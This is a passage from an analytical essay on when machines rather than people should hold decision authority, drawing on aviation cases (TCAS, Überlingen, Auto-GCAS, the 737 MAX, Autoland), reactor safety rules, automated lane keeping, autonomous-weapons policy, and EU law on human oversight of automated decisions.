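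A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and an engine failure alert may be false. The pilot also has to interpret the alert, because the correct response to an engine failure is to abandon the takeoff below V1 and continue it above V1.

Inagaki built a probability model to work out who should have authority once the alert has sounded. It has these parts:

- The engine has really failed, or the alert is false.
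- The pilot judges the alert correct, judges it false, or hesitates.
- A wrong or late decision causes a loss, which depends on the situation.

The model compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the answer changes. Let $r$ be the probability that the alert is right and $s$ the probability that the pilot hesitates past V1 and then tries to stop. Let $L_S$ be the loss from such a late stop, and $L_G$ the loss from continuing with a failed engine at the current speed. If a pilot who decides promptly loses nothing, the computer should continue the takeoff when

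$$r\,L_G < s\,L_S$$

Suppose a late stop has a penalty of 100. With less time left, the pilot is more likely to stop too late, but continuing is also safer because the aircraft is moving faster.

| Alert comes before V1 by | $s$ | $L_G$ | Expected loss, pilot decides | Computer continues, 90% of alerts right | Computer continues, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2% | 90 | 2 | 81 | 45 |
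| 2 seconds | 15% | 20 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| 1 second | 30% | 5 | 30 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The pilot should decide at four seconds and the computer at one. At two seconds, the choice depends on how reliable the alert is. If half of all alerts are false, continuing is better because both engines are probably working. Frequent false alerts might also make pilots hesitate more, which would strengthen the case for letting the computer decide.

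Inagaki's full model leads to the same pattern. The pilot should have authority at speeds far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore concludes that neither full automation nor permanent human authority is right. This is a mathematical result, so it is only as reliable as the estimates of hesitation and loss used in the model.

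A less drastic remedy is to replace "engine failure" on the display with "go" or "abort". Inagaki and colleagues tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The new display significantly reduced overruns, but some still happened when the pilot kept full authority. None happened when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff once the pilot could no longer begin to stop before V1. This is unsurprising, because a computer that prevents late stops also prevents the overruns they cause. A harder test would be an aircraft that can't fly, for example because its controls have jammed. Continuing the takeoff would then be disastrous, and an overrun might be the best outcome left.

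Balachandran and Atkins propose a watchdog that leaves the pilot in control unless an override is needed to prevent a loss of control. It chooses actions with a Markov decision process, the planning method that Electric Elves used for meetings, and a penalty for switching control discourages needless overrides. Their analysis also identifies combinations of speed and runway position at which the aircraft is too far along the runway to stop safely and too slow to take off. Too little thrust can lead to this situation, which is avoided by noticing the slow acceleration early, while stopping is still easy. But their model assumes that every sensor works, so it does not address the false alerts that made Inagaki's problem hard.

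Airlines and manufacturers have mostly chosen to simplify the pilot's decision. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* explains that the risk of stopping rises as the aircraft approaches V1, so crews at high speed usually reject a takeoff only for major malfunctions such as an engine failure or fire. On some aircraft, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The Boeing 777 also applies rudder automatically when the thrust of its two engines differs by 10% or more, which leaves the pilot free to decide whether to stop.

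### Collision advisories

The collision-avoidance device on airliners, known as TCAS, has more time than a pilot near V1, but not enough to consult anyone. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes how it works:

1. The device sends radio questions to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. From the replies it works out their position and altitude.
2. It tests whether another aircraft is a threat, using range and altitude.
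3. If so, it selects a climb or a descent that will give enough vertical distance.
4. If the other aircraft has the same device, the two coordinate, so that one crew gets a climb and the other a descent.

The range test mostly calculates time by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds left.

The device's advisories are calculated for a pilot who starts to respond within 5 seconds and then climbs or descends at about 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If an advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the pilot pulls up after 5 seconds at a quarter of a g, the aircraft will be about 460 feet higher at the closest approach. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it will be about 335 feet higher. Two crews that respond on time gain about 920 feet of separation if they move in opposite directions,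 but none if both descend at the same rate.

Pilots often don't respond as the device assumes. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) examined radar records of responses to climb advisories near Boston. Only 13% of the responses were as quick and strong as assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots in this last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb, so 24% isn't the rate of dangerous errors, though a pilot watching the wrong aircraft can be just as confident in that decision.

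One response is to have the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus first certified this function on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. It removes the variation in response times, but the advisory can still be wrong, for example if the other aircraft reports an incorrect altitude.

TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X, a newer family of devices, looks up the best advisory in a large table. Its designers specified how aircraft are likely to move and set penalties for collisions and needless advisories, and a computer then calculated the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. The explicit penalty for needless advisories is an improvement over TCAS. Researchers have used neural networks to compress such tables, but the standard version doesn't learn in flight.

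### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, but they collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on both planes died.

The final report of the German accident investigators (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both devices warn their crews of nearby traffic |
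| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's device advises a climb, the Boeing's a descent |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing crew followed the device and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the device was advising a climb, but the crew kept descending.

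The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its advisory. Either source would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The advisories would have sent them in opposite directions. The controller's instruction alone would have taken the Tupolev below the Boeing, which would have stayed level without an advisory.

The controller was a poor arbiter that night, for reasons that had little to do with his skill. He was alone, working at two stations while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that should have warned him of the conflict, and the main telephone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system but couldn't reach him. He didn't know about the advisories, and he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.

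The investigators blamed the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advisory, and rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating documents gave the crew reason to treat the controller as the main authority and the device as a backup. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide in January 2001.

In November 2003, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to state clearly that a resolution advisory overrides a controller's instruction. The rule sets the priority in advance because there is no time to decide it in the air.

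A rule like this only works if both crews follow it, and the Boston records suggest that we can't assume they will. Engineers therefore also changed the software so that it depends somewhat less on compliance. If one crew ignores its advisory and both aircraft end up moving in the same vertical direction, version 7.1 of TCAS is better than earlier versions at reversing the other crew's advisory. Europe required version 7.1 on existing airliners by December 2015.

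### Recovering from a dive at the last moment

Aircraft also hit the ground while under control, usually because the crew doesn't know where the terrain is. Inagaki cites a study of such accidents among commercial jets between 1987 and 1996. The ground-proximity device of the time failed to detect the terrain in 30% of them, and another 38% happened because the warning came late or the pilot responded improperly.

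Newer devices compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. They issue a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a predicted collision and a warning at 20 to 30 seconds. This helps with missing and late warnings, but the pilot must still respond correctly. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning at once by pulling up and applying full thrust, but they had forgotten that the speed brakes were still extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that software should retract the brakes then, because it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

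Automation goes further in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which entered service in 2014, takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. When the path comes too close to the terrain, the system performs this maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

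The system acts this late because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second. If its path curves upward at 4 g, it loses about 210 metres before it levels out. It descends another 125 metres for each second of delay, so a system that gave the pilot two seconds to answer a warning would have to issue it at about 460 metres. Pilots on low-level attacks would keep triggering such a system, and they would probably switch it off.

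The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system can save pilots only if they trust it. Waiting until the last moment also makes the decision easier. By then, hardly any pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would still be heading towards it, so the system seldom has to infer what the pilot intends.

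A warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. In Arizona in 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than the speed of sound. His instructor radioed him to recover, without effect. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the trainee regained consciousness.

By the early 2020s, officials had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. That count depends partly on judgments about what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. Calculating a success rate would also require the total number of dangerous dives, including those the system failed to stop. Still, the evidence is unusually direct for a system of this kind, because the aircraft records what the pilot was doing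 when the system took over.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also moved the controls without the pilot's approval. It contributed to two crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle became too large during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. An early version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where g-force was not a useful signal, and removed the g-force requirement. A single angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS, although the aircraft had two.

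On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) traces the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated. After takeoff, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control wheel. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the pilots lost control.

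MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, at 0.27 degrees a second. The tail would have moved 1.1 degrees if the crew responded after 4 seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if they took 10. MCAS could start again 5 seconds after the pilot's last correction.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted tail movement, switching off the tail's electric motor if necessary. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) describes official guidance that assumed a response within 4 seconds. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

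The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found that the tests behind the assumption were incomplete, because Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the real flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had several problems to interpret at once. The pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS. The crews had no procedure for the whole situation, so their response was probably closer to the knowledge-based behaviour in the reactor model than to a practised routine. Response times for that kind of behaviour are longer and vary more.

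A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the evening before with the same fault and an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric motor and landed safely, which shows that the assumed response was possible. But it took them several minutes, and a safety case that depends on people holds only if most crews succeed.

The Ethiopian crew did know about MCAS, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the electric motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The Ethiopian investigators (2022) blamed MCAS. The American and French investigators agreed that it played a central part, but objected that the report neglected the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce thrust.

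The crews were supervisors rather than arbiters. Auto-GCAS doesn't wait for permission either, but its designers made it hard to trigger by mistake and had it return control after one recovery. By contrast, MCAS acted repeatedly on evidence that a single faulty part could produce.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

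### Emergency automatic landing

When a pilot becomes incapacitated, there may be half an hour to act but nobody on board who can land the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland is designed to land it in this situation. The FAA first approved the system in 2020 for the Piper M600, a single-engine propeller aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot doesn't respond.

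Autoland chooses an airport by comparing runway length, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. It broadcasts its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands the aircraft, brakes, and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time. Garmin built it from conventional navigation and control software rather than a model that learned to fly from data.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The system's synthetic voice announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and many early news reports repeated this. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. It explained that Autoland had started automatically because of the low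 cabin pressure, and that the pilots chose to leave it on because of the mountains, the cloud and the risk that their condition might get worse.

Two pilots were watching and could have intervened, so the event was a weaker test than it appeared from the headlines. It was still a complete landing in a real emergency. It also shows that a system can detect a problem without identifying it correctly. The system announced a false diagnosis, but its action was reasonable for either situation.

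When the pilot is unconscious and the passengers can't fly, even an Autoland system that failed one time in ten would be far better than having no one able to land the plane. The requirement for avoiding accidental activation is much stricter, because if Autoland starts by mistake, a healthy pilot has to notice and disconnect it, and other aircraft have to make room.

### Flying with fewer pilots

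Airliners have at least two pilots, partly so that each can check the other. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The system would have to wake the sleeping pilot before that pilot could act as an arbiter.

Long flights would need fewer pilots, and supporters also argue that proper rest would leave crews more alert for landing. But the arbiter time could be long, because the second pilot has to wake up, return to the cockpit and find out what has happened. Grogginess after deep sleep can last half an hour. If a cabin loses pressure at 40,000 feet, a person without oxygen can think clearly for only about 15 to 20 seconds.

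A study of these risks, completed in 2025 for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), concluded that with current cockpit designs, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The main difficulties were pilot incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and a lone pilot's need for toilet breaks. EASA turned instead to studying how better cockpits could make flights with two pilots safer.

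The finding is that evidence for equal safety is missing, not that reduced crews are unsafe. That evidence will be hard to collect because accident records include pilots' errors but rarely the accidents they prevent. An FAA-sponsored working group reported in 2013 that crews dealt with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, nearly all of which ended without incident. A system that replaces the second pilot has to handle those flights too. Autoland could help if the remaining pilot collapsed, but it can't detect that the pilot has misread a clearance.

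Machine learning might eventually fill some of this gap. Airbus finished a project in 2020 in which an A350 used image recognition to take off and land automatically, with pilots on board. Most of its roughly 500 test flights collected video, and the final demonstrations included about 30 takeoffs and landings. By the formula for rare errors, 30 landings without a failure would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. For large airliners, the usual target is less than one failure that would destroy the aircraft per billion flight hours.

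No amount of test flying can establish a rate that low, so regulators have to judge how developers choose training data, define the conditions in which a model may operate, and monitor it in use. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on this for aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and defers guidance on systems that decide on their own.

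## Laws and standards that settle who decides

Some rules assign decisions by time, requiring a machine to act when people can't reliably respond soon enough. Others assign them by stakes, requiring that a person be able to review or stop a decision that could seriously harm someone. Rules based on time usually specify a number of seconds or minutes, but rules based on stakes rarely do, which causes problems when a decision is both serious and urgent.

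### Nuclear reactors

If a reactor's power or pressure passes a set limit, its protection system inserts the control rods within a few seconds, without needing anyone's approval. Operators can also shut the reactor down themselves, but designers are not allowed to rely on them to do so in time.

The fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, and keeping it cool may take further steps, such as closing valves around a leak. Safety analysts assume that operators do nothing useful for a fixed period, often 30 minutes. (In the industry's language, they give "no credit" for operator action.) Operators may act sooner, but the plant has to stay safe if they don't. The period varies between countries:

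- In the UK, the nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles call for automatic protection against fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes.
- Canada's 2014 design requirements for new reactors allow operators at least 30 minutes in the control room and an hour elsewhere, counted from a clear indication that they need to act. Analyses of older Canadian plants typically used 15 minutes.
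- Japanese analyses have traditionally used 10 minutes.
- The United States has no single figure. The American Nuclear Society's standard 58.8 varies the period with the kind of event and adds time for each action.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also compares two times when a plant wants to rely on operators as a backup to digital protection. The *time available* runs until the plant would exceed a safety limit. The *time required* is how long a crew needs to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, which the plant estimates and then checks with crews on a simulator. If the difference is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff examine the case more closely. For example, a crew that has 40 minutes and needs 15 would satisfy a rule that only required 30 minutes to be available, but NRC staff would still look more closely because the margin is 25 minutes.

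Crews can still miss a 30-minute deadline. If response times vary as much as they did in the American simulator data described earlier, a crew with a median response time of 8 minutes would miss it in about 0.03% to 4% of cases, depending on the kind of action.

A fixed period also doesn't stop operators from doing harm before it ends. At Three Mile Island in 1979, pumps started automatically to inject emergency cooling water. Within minutes, the operators cut the flow because a misleading reading suggested the system had too much water, and about half the core melted. Under the British principles, staff should therefore also be unable to cancel a correct safety action.

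### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The original version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. When the system can't continue, it follows these steps:

1. It asks the driver to take over.
2. It strengthens the warning within four seconds if the driver hasn't responded.
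3. If the driver still hasn't taken over ten seconds after the request, it may begin a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
4. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre.

When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a driver takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least about 520 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

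After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, it brakes hard or swerves without waiting for the driver.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The system looks for signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and treats the driver as available only if it detects at least two kinds of sign within 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and then asks them to take over. This is a sensible precaution, but few two-stage systems check whether their arbiters are available.

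Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace when nothing was urgent, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The minimal-risk manoeuvre exists for the slower drivers, although a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself a danger. Even a driver who grasps the wheel in time may still lack situation awareness.

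### Weapons that defend against fast attacks

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. An autonomous weapon is *operator-supervised* if its design lets an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

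Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before forces can use it. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The exempt weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles.

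The exemption exists because an operator may not have time to approve every interception. A missile that appears 10 km away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 33 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds per target could approve six interceptions in that time, so 14 missiles in an attack of 20 would get through.

The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing and a legal review, and its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If it can't complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, it must stop or get further operator input.

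The two exemptions depend on the stakes as well as speed. Both limit the targets to equipment, and the one for weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels doesn't mention time.

"Appropriate" judgment doesn't have to occur at the moment of firing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that nobody has formally defined the appropriate level of judgment, which depends on factors such as the weapon's function and the time available to engage. This flexibility suits weapons that work at very different speeds, but makes it hard for an outsider to say that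 a given level is too low.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive.

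Targeting doctrine is already moving towards human supervision of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. The revision also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics warned at a September hearing that AI targeting may already move faster than people can authenticate.

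### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 allocates by stakes. It covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or prioritise emergency calls. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
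- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A supervisor may be enough, so a single-stage system can comply. The article sets no minimum time for the overseer to act. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside the article because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The Act therefore does not require human oversight of a braking system that has one second to act, but an emergency call centre still has to work out what oversight means when a delay of minutes matters.

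The strictest provision concerns *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Since police are among the main users of such software, this could exempt many of the most serious cases. The check doesn't apply to software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

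A second checker helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2014 Australian study, passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. If two checkers each had that error rate and their errors were independent, both would accept about 2% of such photos. If half of each checker's errors came from lookalikes who fool everyone, both would accept about 7.5%. A watchlist program tends to select lookalikes because it flags the most similar faces.

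These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest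 the decision.

The right applies to individual decisions, not to whole systems. Suppose a lender's software automatically refuses applicants when its confidence is high and refers uncertain cases to an employee. The automatic refusals are still solely automated decisions, even though an employee decides the uncertain cases.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign every decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

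SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to almost all applicants with low scores. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, and the bank wouldn't have one.

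Under the judgment, the legal position depends on what the human does with the first stage's output, not on whether a human is involved. But the Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and a bank employee who follows 98% of scores may still be reading every file.

### Whether the required human can change the outcome

A reviewer can correct an error only with enough time and information to find it. Suppose an office makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour day and has one reviewer, who needs ten minutes to read a file properly. If the law requires a review of every case, the reviewer has one minute for each, but if the office refers only a tenth of its cases, the reviewer has the full ten.

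Hurried review can be worse than none. Let $e$ be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, $k$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $b$ the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review lowers the error rate only if

$$e\,k > (1-e)\,b$$

If 3% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer wrongly reverses 1% of the correct ones, the reviewer has to correct at least 32% of the errors to keep the overall error rate from rising. Correcting 60% of the errors lowers the rate to about 2.2%, while correcting 20% raises it to about 3.4%.

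Human reviewers have sometimes spent almost no time on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so doctors working at that speed could not have been judging each patient's case.

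In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff reportedly lacked time and feared having to justify a change to their superiors, though the low rate alone doesn't show that their reviews were careless.

A person can also have the final say but lack the information to decide well. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to the British military inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified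 the jet as its flight path changed. More time would have helped mainly by bringing new information. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing.

Military organisations don't always plan to check how well such arrangements work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a US congressional watchdog surveyed ten officials, each on a different military AI project, and three didn't know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment.

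### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review cite benefits besides accuracy. A named official who makes a decision has to give reasons for it and answer for it, and the person affected can present facts that the software never had.

Data on private insurers in Medicare, the US public health programme for older people, provide fairly good evidence for the second point. KFF, a health research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those, at least in part. Review therefore changed about 300,000 outcomes, or nearly one refusal in ten, so it clearly wasn't nominal. The original refusals came from people as well as software, and those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't,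 so we can't assume that four fifths of all refusals were wrong.

An appeal can trigger a review even when every channel agrees with high confidence, so it can expose an error they all made. But appeals catch only wrongful refusals, because an applicant who wrongly gets a loan doesn't complain. Many people who are wrongly refused a loan also don't know they can appeal.

Critics of mandatory review argue that lawmakers assume an ability that reviewers often lack. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that requiring it can therefore make a bad system look acceptable. The experiments on advice and time pressure described earlier support the first claim. The second is harder to test because we rarely know whether an organisation would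 have rejected the software if the law hadn't offered human oversight as a safeguard.

Critics also argue that a nominal reviewer absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was at least partly deserved, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to monitor its drivers.

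Delay is the simplest objection to human review and the one with the clearest evidence. If every stroke thrombectomy required a second opinion, some patients would lose their independence, and if a person had to approve each interception, missiles would get through. But this objection applies only to decisions that can't wait. Decisions about loans and benefits usually can wait, and when they can't, a later review may still be able to reverse a refusal.

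Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. To provide that evidence, the Polish job centres could have tested staff on past cases with known errors, allowing the usual amount of time. This would cost far less than reviewing every case badly, but it would be hard to do where nobody can establish the right decision.
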